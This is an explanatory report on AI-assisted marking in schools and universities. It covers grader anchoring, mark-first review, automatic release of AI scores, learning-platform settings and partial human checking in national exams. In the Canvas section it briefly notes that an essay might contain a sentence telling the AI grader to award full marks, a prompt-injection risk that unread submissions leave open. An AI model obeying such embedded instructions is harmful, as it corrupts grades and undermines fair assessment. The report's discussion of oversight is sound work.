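Jisc launched the pilot in 2025 to find out whether AI could reduce the work of marking in a way that staff and students would accept. According to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, a news release from May 2026, 38 colleges and universities tried the education tools Graide (which learns from a grader's comments), Keath and TeacherMatic. A second strand used ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, mainly to build custom assistants.

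Jisc deliberately set few rules. Its main requirement was that a person oversee any AI marking or commenting on a student's work. A lecturer could claim to meet it by re-marking every essay or by glancing at the AI's comments. Institutions also had to tell students that AI was marking their work, as Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* reported in March 2026. Some let students opt out, and others ran the tools on old assignments.

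Jisc gathered its evidence from regular group sessions, feedback forms and one-to-one conversations. These methods are good for finding out what goes wrong when busy people use a tool, but they can't show how often it happens. The findings from May include no marking times, override rates or comparisons with a reference standard. Ayrshire College's digital learning team leader described a "huge increase" in the use of TeacherMatic there, which suggests that staff liked it but not that its marks were right.

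The pilot was due to finish in August 2026. *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), a post by Student Voice AI, a company that sells analysis of student comments, says Jisc compiled the evidence in a report on 3 November. According to the post, the strongest uses were limited tasks such as structuring feedback and expanding a grader's notes.

### Steering, and clicking "next"

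Jisc calls the first problem unintentional steering, where graders let the AI's feedback influence them instead of reviewing it critically. This can happen even if every comment is correct. Suppose a history essay tells the story of a war when the assignment was to explain its causes. The AI comments sensibly on the structure, sources and referencing, but doesn't mention that the essay doesn't explain the causes. Checking the comments wouldn't reveal this omission, and because the feedback looks complete, the grader may not consider what it left out.

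The second problem is that graders may only skim the essay and the AI's feedback, then click "next". Participants had a reason for this, though at first it looked to Jisc like a lack of diligence. They were using AI to reduce their workload, which means trusting it with part of the job. If they had to study both the essay and the feedback carefully, they might as well have done the marking themselves. The effort model described earlier gives the same result.

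This reasoning holds only if the point of the AI is to save time. Tom Moule, Jisc's senior AI specialist, suggested in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) that academics could instead "do more with the same", giving richer and faster feedback for no extra effort. In that case, graders could check carefully and still benefit from using AI. But the pilot's aim was to reduce workload, and a college that joined for that reason would still need as many hours for marking.

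### Notes first, then two drafts

Jisc calls its remedy dual marking. (The news release mentions "parallel marking", which seems to be the same thing.) It has four steps:

1. The grader reads the work and makes notes on how effective it is overall and on anything that stands out.
2. The grader sees the AI's draft feedback.
3. The grader gives the AI the notes, along with any criticisms of the draft.
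4. The AI writes a second draft.

A grader who had already noted "tells the story, doesn't explain the causes" would see at once that the AI's draft on the history essay had missed this. The process saves time because the grader concentrates on the essay as a whole while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes detailed comments.

The weakness is that many marking schemes award the marks for those criteria. Suppose an essay has five criteria worth 20 marks each, and the AI suggests 16, 15, 14, 12 and 11, a total of 68. A grader who wrote down 60 would know that they disagreed by eight marks, but not on which criterion. A grader who wrote only "good sources, weak argument" might not notice any disagreement, because that description fits a 60 as well as a 68. Notes can protect the comments from steering, but to protect the score, the grader needs to write down a score, preferably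 for each criterion, which Jisc's version doesn't require.

The second draft can also introduce new mistakes. Jisc's *Formative First* reports that several institutions got slightly different results when they ran the same work through an AI more than once. A second draft means running the AI again, so it could change a comment that the grader had already checked. The tool could highlight any changes between drafts, or lock the parts the grader had approved, so that the grader doesn't have to read the whole thing twice.

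Using the AI only to expand the grader's notes would be simpler. The AI wouldn't produce a separate assessment that could sway the grader, but it also couldn't flag anything the grader had overlooked.

Jisc recommends starting with formative work, which students do for practice and feedback rather than a final mark. Dual marking suits this work well because the comments matter most and a wrong score does less harm. Misleading comments can still lead students to make the wrong revisions, so Jisc wants people to keep checking formative feedback too.

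### Blind and sighted second marking

Universities face a similar choice when two people mark the same work. The second marker can see the first marker's score, which is called sighted second marking, or mark without knowing it, which is called blind second marking. Most AI marking tools work like sighted second marking, with the AI as the first marker. In mark-first review, the person marks blind until they have recorded a judgement.

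Agreement means much less when the second marker has seen the first score, just as it does when graders have seen the same AI judgement. The analysts of school improvement plans and the people labelling quotations, both described earlier, agreed with an AI much more often when they could see its suggestions.

But in mark-first review, the grader still sees the AI's view before settling on a final score. Choosing first was one of the three forcing designs in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment. When the AI was wrong, people using those designs still did much worse than people with no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so choosing first probably didn't stop people from giving up good answers. A grader who has read an essay closely may be harder to sway than someone choosing ingredient swaps in an online experiment.

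If the AI's score does sway graders, mark-first review makes the change visible. For the anchored grader described earlier, an ordinary marking tool would record the AI's 68 and her final 62, and she would appear to have corrected an AI score that was too high. A mark-first tool would also record her own first score of 55, showing that she raised it by seven marks after seeing the AI's. With reference scores for a sample of essays, the institution could then check whether graders' scores became more or less accurate after they saw the AI's.

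### AI drafts that appear after the score

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* reports a field experiment that shows what an AI can contribute after graders have scored the work. Researchers at Princeton ran it in autumn 2025 in a machine learning course, with 11 teaching assistants and 88 participating students. Written comments were optional in the course, and graders had rarely given them.

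The teaching assistants marked four assignments in Gradescope, using a browser extension that added a "Done Grading" button. When they clicked it, the extension showed a draft comment for about half of the submissions, chosen at random. They could use the draft, edit it or ignore it. The drafts came from o4-mini, a small and now old model. The same person marked every answer to a given question, so the researchers could compare answers with and without a draft while keeping the grader the same.

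| Outcome | Effect of offering a draft | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of submissions with a comment | +10.8 percentage points | 8.6 to 13.0 |
| Average length of comment | +39.8 characters | 33.0 to 46.6 |
| Time per character | +0.29 seconds | −0.39 to 0.97 |
| Students' rating of usefulness (out of 5) | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.12 |

Judging from the sample sizes, graders commented on roughly 32% of submissions when they had a draft and 22% when they didn't. The increase of 40 characters, about seven words, is an average over all submissions, including those with no comment. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because some teaching assistants saved good drafts and reused them on submissions that hadn't come with one.

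Graders took about as long to write each character with a draft as without one, so writing more probably took more time in total. The results for time and usefulness are less reliable than the other two, because they cover only submissions that got a comment, and the drafts affected which submissions got one. Still, the result for time fits the FeedbackWriter trial, where graders wrote much longer comments in about the same time. Both results support Moule's idea that AI gives students more feedback, and neither shows graders finishing early.

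Teaching assistants also used the drafts less by the end of the semester, in 34% of their comments on the last assignment compared with 60% on the first and 78% on the second. They wrote fewer comments as the semester went on, with or without drafts. One suggested that having the software grade half of the questions automatically would be a bigger incentive. This is the conflict Jisc describes, because that grader would most like to hand over work the researchers had deliberately left to people.

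How often people used the drafts was a poor guide to how useful they found them. Graduate teaching assistants used them in 82% of their comments but rated them 2.79 out of 5 for usefulness, while undergraduates used them in 41% and rated them 3.25.

In 3.9% of cases, about 55 of 1,410, the teaching assistant said after reading the draft that they would have given a lower grade. Several recalled drafts pointing out errors they had missed, and one compared the drafts to an attention check. So an AI can still help correct a score when its draft appears after the grader has finished.

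Nobody compared those 55 lower grades with reference scores, so we don't know how many would have been right. The paper doesn't describe any cases where a grader raised a score because of a draft. A comment about what a student got wrong is more likely to reveal a missed error than an unfair deduction, so if graders acted on these drafts, scores might mostly go down. A mark-first tool could reduce this risk by also pointing out work that may deserve more credit.

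Every teaching assistant scored before seeing the AI's comments, so the experiment had no comparison group and can't show that scoring first made the scores more accurate.

### How much time is left to save

Mark-first review still leaves the grader to read and judge every piece of work, so most of the saving has to come from writing comments. Here is an invented example for an essay that takes 10 minutes to read and judge and another 10 to comment on:

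| Workflow | Reading and judging | Comments | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Notes first, then direct and check the AI's drafts | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Skim and click "next" | 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

The careful workflow saves a quarter of the time, while skimming saves nine tenths. When an exam script needs a score but no comments, marking first saves no time, and looking at the AI's view afterwards adds to it. Jisc's remedy can therefore preserve oversight and reduce workload only when comments are a substantial part of the job.

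Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) report a much bigger time saving in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*. They tested a tool built on GPT-4 on portfolios that trainee teachers in Australia submit at the end of their degree. The tool matched passages from the portfolio to the rubric and drafted feedback with suggested scores. The researchers asked assessors to form an initial judgement before seeing its output. On average, marking a portfolio took 79 minutes without the AI and about 13 with it.

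Only six assessors took part. Each marked one portfolio without the AI and then a different one with it, so practice or an easier second portfolio could explain part of the difference. The times with AI are also approximate. One assessor's time without AI was 175 minutes, in a session the paper lists as 90 minutes long, but leaving that person out barely changes the percentage of time saved.

The 13 minutes look very short for a proper mark-first review. A portfolio contains lesson plans, samples of pupils' work and a reflective commentary, and assessors at this university normally spend three to four hours on one. With the AI, the feedback covered an average of 6.8 standards at 89 words each:

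6.8 × 89 = 605 words

Reading that takes about two and a half minutes, which left the assessors roughly 11 minutes to read the portfolio, form their own judgement, check the AI's evidence and edit the feedback. They may have relied on the AI to find the relevant passages, which would save a lot of time but mean that they judged only what it had found. The paper's description of the session starts with assessors generating the AI's draft and doesn't mention anyone recording a judgement first.

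The workflow also asked assessors to explain their reasoning when they disagreed with the AI, which made agreeing quicker. Ersozlu and colleagues found that feedback written with AI cited evidence more often, but they didn't measure whether the scores were right, and they warn against treating the time savings as stable estimates. Several assessors said they needed to slow down on borderline decisions because a fluent draft could hide weak evidence.

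Staff at Wensleydale School in the Yorkshire Dales marked mock exams themselves alongside an AI, and their workload went up. EdExec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*, which summarises a BBC report, describes the increase as temporary. The headteacher hopes the technology will eventually give faster, more detailed feedback and reduce the bias that can arise when teachers know their pupils.

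A school has good reason to mark everything twice during a trial, since it needs independent human scores to check the AI's accuracy. But the extra work ends only if teachers later stop marking some of the answers. The school also has to pay about 45p for the AI to mark each extended answer, or about £270 if 120 pupils write five each.

### Double Marker: marking a few scripts blind

No More Marking, a company that runs assessments for schools, keeps teachers' judgement independent but asks them to do much less judging. Its system is for mock exams in GCSE English, which pupils in England take at about 16. According to *Double Marker*, the company's guide for schools, the AI ranks all the scripts using comparative judgement. In this method, a judge repeatedly decides which of two pieces of work is better, and software turns those decisions into a scale.

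Each teacher then marks about six or seven scripts, instead of the whole year group's, using the exam board's mark scheme and without seeing the AI's results. The software uses the teachers' marks to adjust the AI's scale, and can, for example, lower all the AI's marks if they are generally three too high. It also flags scripts where the teacher and the AI differ widely, and a senior marker can override the AI's mark.

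Unlike a grader in Jisc's workflow, these teachers never have to reconsider their marks after seeing the AI's. Their marks therefore remain a fair test of the AI, at least for the sample. (The senior marker would ideally see flagged scripts without either mark, to avoid being anchored by them.)

The sample can reveal a general tendency to be harsh or generous, but is much less useful for finding individual mistakes. If the AI misreads one pupil's handwriting and ranks a good essay near the bottom, adjusting the whole scale won't put that essay in the right place. The large difference would trigger a flag if a teacher had also marked the script, but when teachers mark one script in ten, nine out of ten mistakes like this would go unnoticed. The adjustment also makes the AI's marks as generous as the teachers', whether or not the teachers are applying the national standard correctly.

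No More Marking tried the system with 14 schools in June and July 2026 and arranged another round for 50 schools in the autumn. The guide doesn't report how accurate the final marks were in the first round.

### When the first judgement is wrong

One drawback of asking graders to commit to a score is that they may defend it when the AI is right. None of these trials measured how often this happens. The 55 cases in the machine learning course show that some graders will reconsider, but they don't show how many other drafts contained a valid criticism that the grader dismissed. The radiologists mentioned earlier gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so experts can err in this direction.

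Suppose a grader working alone marks 85% of yes-or-no rubric items correctly, the AI marks 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader right | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| Grader wrong | 13.5% | 1.5% |

They disagree on 22% of items (13.5% + 8.5%). If the grader always keeps the first judgement, the final scores are 85% accurate and the AI has contributed nothing. If the grader always gives way, they are 90% accurate and the grader has contributed nothing. If the grader rereads the answer whenever they disagree and makes the right choice 80% of the time, accuracy rises above either:

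76.5% + 0.8 × 22% = 94.1%

With these numbers, the AI is right in about three fifths of the disagreements, so a stubborn grader does more harm than a deferential one. If the AI were less accurate than the grader, deferring would do more harm. In practice, graders and the AI probably make some of the same mistakes, for instance where the rubric is unclear. More than 1.5% of items would then be scored wrongly with no disagreement to flag them.

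A mark-first tool can help by comparing the grader's score with the AI's and prompting a second look only where they differ. The grader could skip the second look for the other 78% of items. A hurried grader could still defeat the system by entering the same score for every essay just to see the AI's, but the institution could easily spot this in the record.

For scores on a longer scale, the tool could prompt graders to recheck a score without showing them the AI's. A grader who had given a criterion 11 out of 20 would learn that the AI's score differed by at least three marks, but not in which direction. They would have to go back to the essay to decide whether 11 was too high, too low or right. This wouldn't work for yes-or-no items, where telling graders that the AI's answer differs from theirs also reveals what it is.

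## Grades sent to students without review

In most of the workflows described so far, a grader can see the AI's score before the student does. Steven Swanson, who teaches mechatronics (a mix of mechanical, electrical and software engineering), built a marking tool that could skip this step, but later removed the feature. He explains why in *I Built an AI Grading Tool. Then a Student Thanked Me* (Swanson, 2026), an essay for the education news site EdSurge.

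### The comment Swanson hadn't seen

In 2024, Swanson chaperoned field trips on two consecutive school days and came back to about 450 ungraded assignments. He had graded earlier backlogs as credit or no credit, without comments. This one led him to build an AI tool, and he spent hours tuning it to grade against his rubric, instructions and handouts. Its most automated feature, auto-return, sent the AI's score and comment to the student without a click from him, even for late work.

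A student told Swanson that an encouraging comment had motivated him to redo and resubmit an assignment. Swanson had never seen the comment. It was accurate and had done what feedback is supposed to do, but it bothered Swanson that the student thought the encouragement came from his teacher.

Swanson removed auto-return in April 2026, along with the automatic grading of late work, and replaced it with a review dashboard. The AI still drafts every score and comment, but he now edits, overrides, rejects or returns them himself. He writes that review has to mean checking the work against the rubric, rather than glancing at the score and approving it. The dashboard can't enforce that, since a tired teacher could still approve a score without checking the work.

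The student wouldn't have thanked Swanson for the comment if it had been labeled as AI-written and unreviewed, so a label might have solved the problem that prompted the change. But Swanson also believes that a person must be accountable for every grade, and a label doesn't make anyone accountable.

He has found that students will tell him "The AI got this wrong" much more readily than they will tell him he made a mistake. A few times the tool took off points for work it couldn't detect, usually because the student had submitted a cropped screenshot or written too lightly. When the students came to him, he looked at the work and restored the points. He and one of his administrators agreed that he should regrade any contested work by hand.

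This is one developer's account of his own tool, and it gives no error rates. Swanson doesn't say whether those wrong deductions went out under auto-return or after he had reviewed them. If he did review them, he missed the errors too. Students blame the AI for the grades, although Swanson says the grades are his, and they may find it easier to complain because they don't think of a grade as his judgement.

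### Suggested, reviewed, approved, released

A score can be in four states. It is suggested once the AI has produced it, and reviewed once a grader has compared it with the student's work. It is approved when the grader accepts responsibility for it, with or without changes, and released when the student can see it. Software can easily record when a score is suggested, approved or released, but it can detect only indirect signs of review, such as how long the grader had the script open.

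Default release lets a score skip review and approval, and some products work this way by design. YouTestMe, an online exam platform, can show students the AI's score for an essay, with an explanation, as soon as they finish a test. Other designs involve a person but make it easy to skip the review:

| Design | How a score can go out unread |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-filled score that posts automatically | The grader saves the AI's score without reading the work, and the student sees it at once |
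| Timer | All the scores go out on a set date, including those the grader hasn't reached |
| "Approve all" button | The grader reads a few scripts, then approves and releases the whole class's scores with one click |
| Release when the last script is opened | The software treats opening a script as approving its score, so paging through the class is enough |

A timer that releases only approved scores can also be a safeguard, because it gives the grader time to correct mistakes before students see them. The University of Toronto (2026) tells instructors how to schedule the release of comments and grades in its version of Canvas, with comments going out first if the dates differ. A timer is dangerous if it also releases scores nobody has approved.

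Vendors know that people approve scores without reading. Edutopia reports that Adamante, of the commercial essay grader CoGrader, regularly urges teachers to read the comments carefully before clicking "approve."

The choice of design matters most when the grader runs out of time. Suppose an AI scores 200 assignments and gets 20 wrong. The teacher has time to review 120 before the deadline. Those contain 12 of the errors, and she corrects 9.

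| Rule | Students with a score on time | Wrong scores released | Students still waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default release | 200 | 11 (3 missed, 8 never reviewed) | 0 |
| Release only after approval | 120 | 3 | 80 |

Requiring approval gives the teacher no extra time to review, so when she runs short, students wait for their scores instead of receiving wrong ones. But with 80 students waiting, she has a good reason to click "approve all." The students would then get the same 11 wrong scores as under default release, and the record would show that she had approved them.

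### What an untouched default can't show

Research outside marking gives good evidence that defaults change what people do. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out choice, where the option applied unless people declined it, with an opt-in choice, where people had to ask for it. Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average increase was 27 percentage points.

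The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and significantly negative in two. About 98% of the variation in the effect reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to a default's effect in any particular marking tool. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies.

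People may keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, because keeping it is easier, or because it feels like the status quo. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how likely each study's design was to trigger these reactions. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations or like the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, but the researchers note that the studies seldom varied how hard it was to opt out.

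A teacher who sees a pre-filled 14 out of 20 might keep it because it looks like advice, because keeping it is quicker, or because any other score feels like a change that needs a justification. The teacher could keep it for any of these reasons without comparing it with the student's work.

*The Limits of Defaults* describes a study of organ donation that helps show how misleading an untouched default can be:

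| Default | Share who chose to donate |
| --- | --- |
| Donate | 82% |
| None (people had to choose) | 79% |
| Don't donate | 42% |

When the default was not to donate, 58% of people left it in place. But when people had to choose, only 21% declined. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 37 of every 58 people who left the default alone would have agreed to donate if they had been made to choose:

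(58 − 21) ÷ 58 = 64%

It would have been wrong to read most of those untouched forms as refusals. The size of the error would differ in marking, where teachers have professional duties and the AI's score is often right. But an untouched score in a log is no better as evidence that the teacher agreed with the AI.

The table also shows that a default does little harm when most people would have chosen it anyway. Making donation the default raised the rate by only three points over a free choice, because most people already wanted to donate. If an AI's scores are nearly always right, releasing them by default will usually produce the same result as careful review. Most of the harm falls on students with wrong scores, whom a grader can't identify without reviewing the work.

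Some tools also make it harder to see afterwards where a score came from. Buzz, a learning platform from Agilix, marks each AI-suggested score with a sparkle icon, which disappears when the teacher edits or submits the score. The gradebook then looks the same whether the teacher marked the work from scratch or accepted the AI's score, although the score history still shows the suggestion.

### Canvas, Google Classroom, Moodle and Markly

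Two separate settings usually determine whether a student can receive an AI score that no grader has reviewed. One lets the AI suggest scores, and the other controls when students see them. A school can set one carefully and overlook the other.

Instructure released the AI grading feature for its Canvas learning platform on 18 April 2026. It is off by default, and institutions can turn it on for an account, a sub-account or a single course. According to Instructure's undated guide, *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader?*, the instructor clicks "Auto-Evaluate," the software fills in a rating and comment for every rubric item, and the instructor then clicks "Submit Assessment." The guide tells instructors to review everything before submitting, but describes no check that they have done so.

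Instructure's *How do I select a grade posting policy for a course* (undated) explains that Canvas students can see most grades as soon as they are in the gradebook, unless the instructor has switched to manual posting. An instructor who has opened a student's work can therefore produce an AI score and show it to the student in two clicks. Switching to manual posting later doesn't hide grades students can already see. Chapman University's *Manual posting policies vs hiding grades in Canvas* (2025) warns instructors that students may start asking about their grades when only two or three of 20 essays have been graded.

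Students see an "AI-Assisted" label on the evaluation, which doesn't tell them whether the instructor read it. Instructure also warns that the feature doesn't check factual claims and has only limited defences against attempts to manipulate the grading. An instructor who reads an essay might notice a made-up statistic or a sentence telling the AI to award full marks, but either could go unnoticed if nobody reads it.

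**Google Classroom.** Google's own AI drafts comments rather than scores. Google's February 2026 notice, *Educators can now get help drafting personalized guidance on written assignments*, says teachers click "Help me write" for a draft, which they can edit before sharing. AI scores come from other companies' tools that connect to Classroom.

Google's *Set & update grades*, an undated guide for developers, distinguishes draft grades, which only teachers can see, from assigned grades, which Google Classroom reports to students. Teachers working in Classroom itself have to save a draft grade before assigning one, but a connected program can set both at once and can also return work to students. Google suggests that developers set only the draft grade if they want the teacher to review it, but leaves the choice to them. Wayground, whose AI grader works with Classroom, says in a June 2026 help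 page that it sets only draft grades. The teacher still chooses when to return the work, and can return a whole class's work at once.

Moodle, an open-source platform, gets AI marking mainly from plugins, which anyone can write. Moodle's *AI Text* lists 311 sites using one such plugin, a quiz question that sends students' written answers to a language model. Cursive's *Generative AI In Assessment Webinar* says the plugin gives students feedback in real time and passes estimated marks to the quiz's marking system. In December 2025, a user reported an error that a teacher would have noticed when checking the feedback: the plugin had returned a block of raw code containing a comment and a mark of 10, but had recorded no grade. He said students would see the code as their feedback.

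Moodle's *Essay (auto-grade)* plugin is simpler and more widely used, with 1,731 sites running it. It doesn't use a language model. As soon as a student submits an essay, the plugin gives it a provisional grade based on the number of words, sentences and target phrases, and that grade stands unless a teacher overrides it.

For assignments, teachers can hold grades back with a marking workflow. Moodle's *Assignment settings*, which is undated, lists six stages:

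1. Not marked
2. In marking
3. Marking completed
4. In review
5. Ready for release
6. Released

Moodle's marking stages are close to the four states above, but the University of Nottingham tells staff that only "Released" has any real effect. The earlier stages are labels, and someone can select "In review" without reviewing anything. UCL's *Marking Administration in Moodle Assignment* explains that staff can also change the stage for many students at once.

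Moodle's grading workflow is optional. Without it, students can see each grade as soon as a teacher enters it, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Moodle grading workflow*. A Moodle administrator can turn the workflow on for every new assignment and lock it so that teachers can't turn it off. In LSE's *Use Marking workflow for Assignments*, the workflow is on by default, but teachers can change the setting. These settings apply only to assignments, so a school that uses AI marking in quizzes has to check the quiz settings separately.

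Singapore's Ministry of Education developed Markly for essays and other long answers. Tushara (*New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, 2026) reports that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can use it, and that some schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. A ministry spokesperson told her that teachers "review, edit or reject" Markly's suggestions before students receive any feedback.

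Markly can also give grades. Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in the pilot, leaves this feature off because he wants students to think about the feedback rather than how well they did. He grades the finished work without AI.

| Product and date of documentation | Can a student get an unread AI score? | Default | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canvas (April 2026, plus undated guides) | Yes, if the instructor submits it without reading | AI grading is off; submitted grades post automatically | The institution controls AI grading, including by course; instructors control posting |
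| Google Classroom (February 2026, plus an undated guide) | Yes, if a connected tool assigns and returns it | Grades that teachers enter stay drafts until returned | The connected tool's developer; teachers can return grades in bulk |
| Moodle (undated) | Yes, with some plugins | Assignment grades appear once entered; plugins vary | Teachers, unless an administrator locks the workflow |
| Markly (ministry statement, September 2026) | Not under the ministry's rule | Teachers review before students see anything | The ministry sets the rule; teachers can leave AI grades off |

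Moodle gives institutions the strongest documented control because an administrator can stop teachers from turning off the workflow. Markly has the strictest rule, but the evidence for it comes from a spokesperson, not a manual. Neither guarantees that a teacher reads the work before releasing a score.

### When speed is worth some wrong scores

Automatic release is easiest to justify for practice work, where students need to know quickly whether they are on the right track. In Catalyst IT Europe's *Plugin Spotlight*, the developer of the AI Text plugin argues that students have often forgotten the details of a task by the time feedback arrives. He recommends the plugin for practice but not for high-stakes assessment, partly because a language model may respond differently to similar prompts.

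Review also takes longer than the few seconds a teacher might need to read a comment, because the work has to wait until the teacher is free. Imagine Learning's *Grading Assistant AI Tool in Imagine EdgeEX Accelerates Teacher Response Times* (2025) reports that teachers who used its AI-suggested comments returned feedback about 9 hours (nearly 28%) sooner than other teachers. Those figures imply that the average wait fell from about 32 hours to 23, so students still waited almost a day even with AI drafts. The figures come from the vendor, and teachers who chose the tool may have been faster anyway.

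Whether the delay from teacher review matters depends on the task. Reviewed feedback was fast enough for Ghazali's students, who were on their sixth draft of a social media post two weeks after finishing the first. He estimated that the whole process would take three weeks instead of most of a term. The same wait would be much too long for a student practising the past tense, who could write 20 sentences with the same mistake before the teacher looked at one.

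The argument that faster AI feedback improves learning is stronger than the evidence for it. Arizona State University's *The AI tool giving teachers time back* (2026) reports that at one Louisiana school using a tool called Magna, the share of students earning the top score in Advanced Placement courses rose from 12% to 35% in a semester. The comparison is with earlier semesters, so the students, the teaching or the course could also have changed. It also doesn't separate the effect of faster feedback from that of more feedback.

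Automatic release looks better when the alternative is no feedback. Under Swanson's old system of credit or no credit, students weren't told what they had done wrong, and a student who was practising a method incorrectly could carry the mistake into the next unit. An AI that is right nine times out of ten would probably help most of those students. For the rest, a wrong correction could be worse than no feedback, because they might unlearn something they had understood.

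The type of feedback also matters, because students can look up a spelling correction in a dictionary but can't so easily check a comment that their argument is weak. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2021) described an English assistant that sends comments on spelling and grammar directly to students, leaving teachers to concentrate on things like persuasiveness and tone. That practice may have changed, since Apolitical's *Student Learning Space* says that teachers now have to review AI feedback across the platform's tools.

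Several conditions would make automatic release safer:

- **A specific label.** "Marked by AI, not checked by your teacher" tells a student much more than "AI-assisted." The label should change if the teacher later reviews the score.
- **An easy way to challenge the score.** A button beside the score would help students who are too shy to approach a teacher, and a person should answer the challenge. This works well for missing pages and faint handwriting. It works less well for a wrong explanation of something the student is still learning, and students have little reason to report scores that are too high.
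- **No effect on the recorded grade.** Small pieces of work add up. If homework counts for 20% of a course and the AI marks every piece five points too low out of 100, each student loses one point from the course mark. Practice scores should therefore stay out of the gradebook, or carry no weight in it.
- **Checks before and after release.** Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) says that the country's higher education institutions validate AI grading tools for reliability before using them. A teacher can then review a sample of released scores each week. GovTech's *Mr Mark*, a Singapore government project, uses review in a similar way: students get immediate marks for repeated attempts, and teachers look through the answers afterwards for common misconceptions.

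The rule about recorded grades matters most because it makes the other failures easier to repair. A teacher who finds that the AI was too generous on a practice exercise can tell the class. If the scores already count, she has to take marks away from students who have seen them. One grader in Faas and colleagues' study felt bad about lowering marks even before release. Some public examinations release machine scores that count, and legal duties of review may limit what schools can automate. For everyday classroom grades, though, teachers nearly always have time to review the scores first.

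## Public examinations where people check only some scripts

Swanson could check every score before his students saw it. An examination authority with 50,000 scripts and a results date a few weeks away may have to release most machine scores without anyone checking them, and choose which scripts a person will mark. Much then depends on routing, the rule for choosing those scripts.

### New Zealand's writing test

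School students in New Zealand take literacy and numeracy tests, known as co-requisites, alongside the national qualification, NCEA. The Otago Daily Times reported on a 2026 paper for the conference of the Post Primary Teachers' Association (PPTA), the secondary teachers' union. According to the paper, the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) was using AI to mark the reading, writing and maths tests, and the AI agreed with human markers more than 80% of the time. This had helped reduce the number of check markers from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026.

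NZQA's own account, *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau*, describes a narrower use of AI, which scores only the extended answers in the Writing test. Since 2021, software has also marked Reading, but only multiple-choice and other very short answers. People still mark the written answers in Numeracy.

In a pilot with about 35,000 responses from September 2024, the AI and human markers agreed about 80% of the time, apparently on whether the student had passed. *Shortened timeframes for NCEA co-requisite results release May 2025 update* (Klinkum, 2025), a briefing from NZQA's chief executive to the education minister, compares this with three rates of agreement between people: 87% when supervisors check exam marking, 83% when students ask for a mark to be reconsidered, and 75% when NZQA moderates schools' own marking. The AI's rate was below the first two and above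 the third. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from other assessments and students who challenge a mark aren't typical.

NZQA reports using 43 markers in May 2025, the first round in which AI scores counted. That fits the decline the union describes, but the markers had a different job in 2024. The AI was on trial that year, so students received human marks and nobody was checking AI scores that counted.

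### Checking around the pass mark

In May 2025, graders marked 20,128 responses, just over 36% of the total. NZQA chose scripts close to the pass mark and any where the model's confidence was low. If either of a student's two pieces of writing was chosen, a grader marked both. The graders couldn't see the AI's score, and their score replaced it wherever the two differed.

NZQA switched to a model of its own in May 2026. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, an independent evaluation that NZQA commissioned, describe which scripts now go to graders:

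- about 5,500 that the model flags for low confidence or a safety concern
- up to 1,000 to which it gave the rarer scores of 1 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4
- about 10,000 near the expected pass mark.

Graders check about 30% of all scripts, and they still mark blind. The share seems to be falling. NZQA's website gives it as about 40%, and PPTA's *ICT Advisory Committee meeting minutes for regional distribution* (2026) record that NZQA told the union in April that the share was 36%, and that NZQA wanted to keep it there because people needed to trust the marking.

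Concentrating on the pass mark makes sense because the only grades are Achieved and Not Achieved. If the AI scores a strong student two points too low, the student still passes. Before the 2025 round, NZQA estimated what the checks would achieve with 50,000 students:

| Responses checked | Expected agreement with human marking | Students whose result would differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 80% | about 10,000 |
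| 5,000 | 83% | 8,500 |
| 20,000 | 93% | 3,500 |

Going from 5,000 checks to 20,000 would therefore change the result for about 5,000 students, or one for every three extra scripts marked. These figures were theoretical, and the AI would have been right in some of the remaining 3,500 cases. Still, they suggest that the extra 15,000 checks would have been worth doing.

One weakness is that NZQA sets the pass mark only after marking has finished, so it has to use an estimate to choose which scripts to check. Suppose it expects a pass mark of 20 and checks every script that scored from 18 to 22. If the final pass mark is 24, nobody will have checked the scripts that scored 23 or 24, where one point could change the result. NZQA could avoid this by sending out a second batch for checking once it knows the pass mark, although that would delay the results.

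Errors far from the pass mark also matter because students who fail receive a report on how they did against each outcome of the standard. Graders' scores for content, language and structure correlated with each other at 0.61 to 0.63, while the AI's correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. The AI seems to score something close to a general impression three times. That may do little harm to the total, but it makes the feedback less useful to a student who has good ideas and organises them badly.

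Dong and Darr found that the AI and the graders agreed closely near the pass mark. They suggest that NZQA could check fewer of those scripts or have graders review the AI's scores instead of marking blind. Reviewing would probably be quicker, but graders could anchor on the AI's scores for scripts where a point or two decides the result. NZQA also retrains the model on the graders' scores, so if the AI's scores influenced theirs, the next model would be trained partly on the current model's judgments. Checking fewer scripts, but still marking them blind, seems the better way to save time.

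### Texas: 28% of 9.7 million responses

The STAAR tests in Texas use what the state calls hybrid scoring. A program scores every written answer in English, and at least a quarter then go to people. People score all the Spanish answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million short answers and essays in reading and language arts, of which 28.2% went to people. As in New Zealand, the graders don't see the machine's score, and their score is final.

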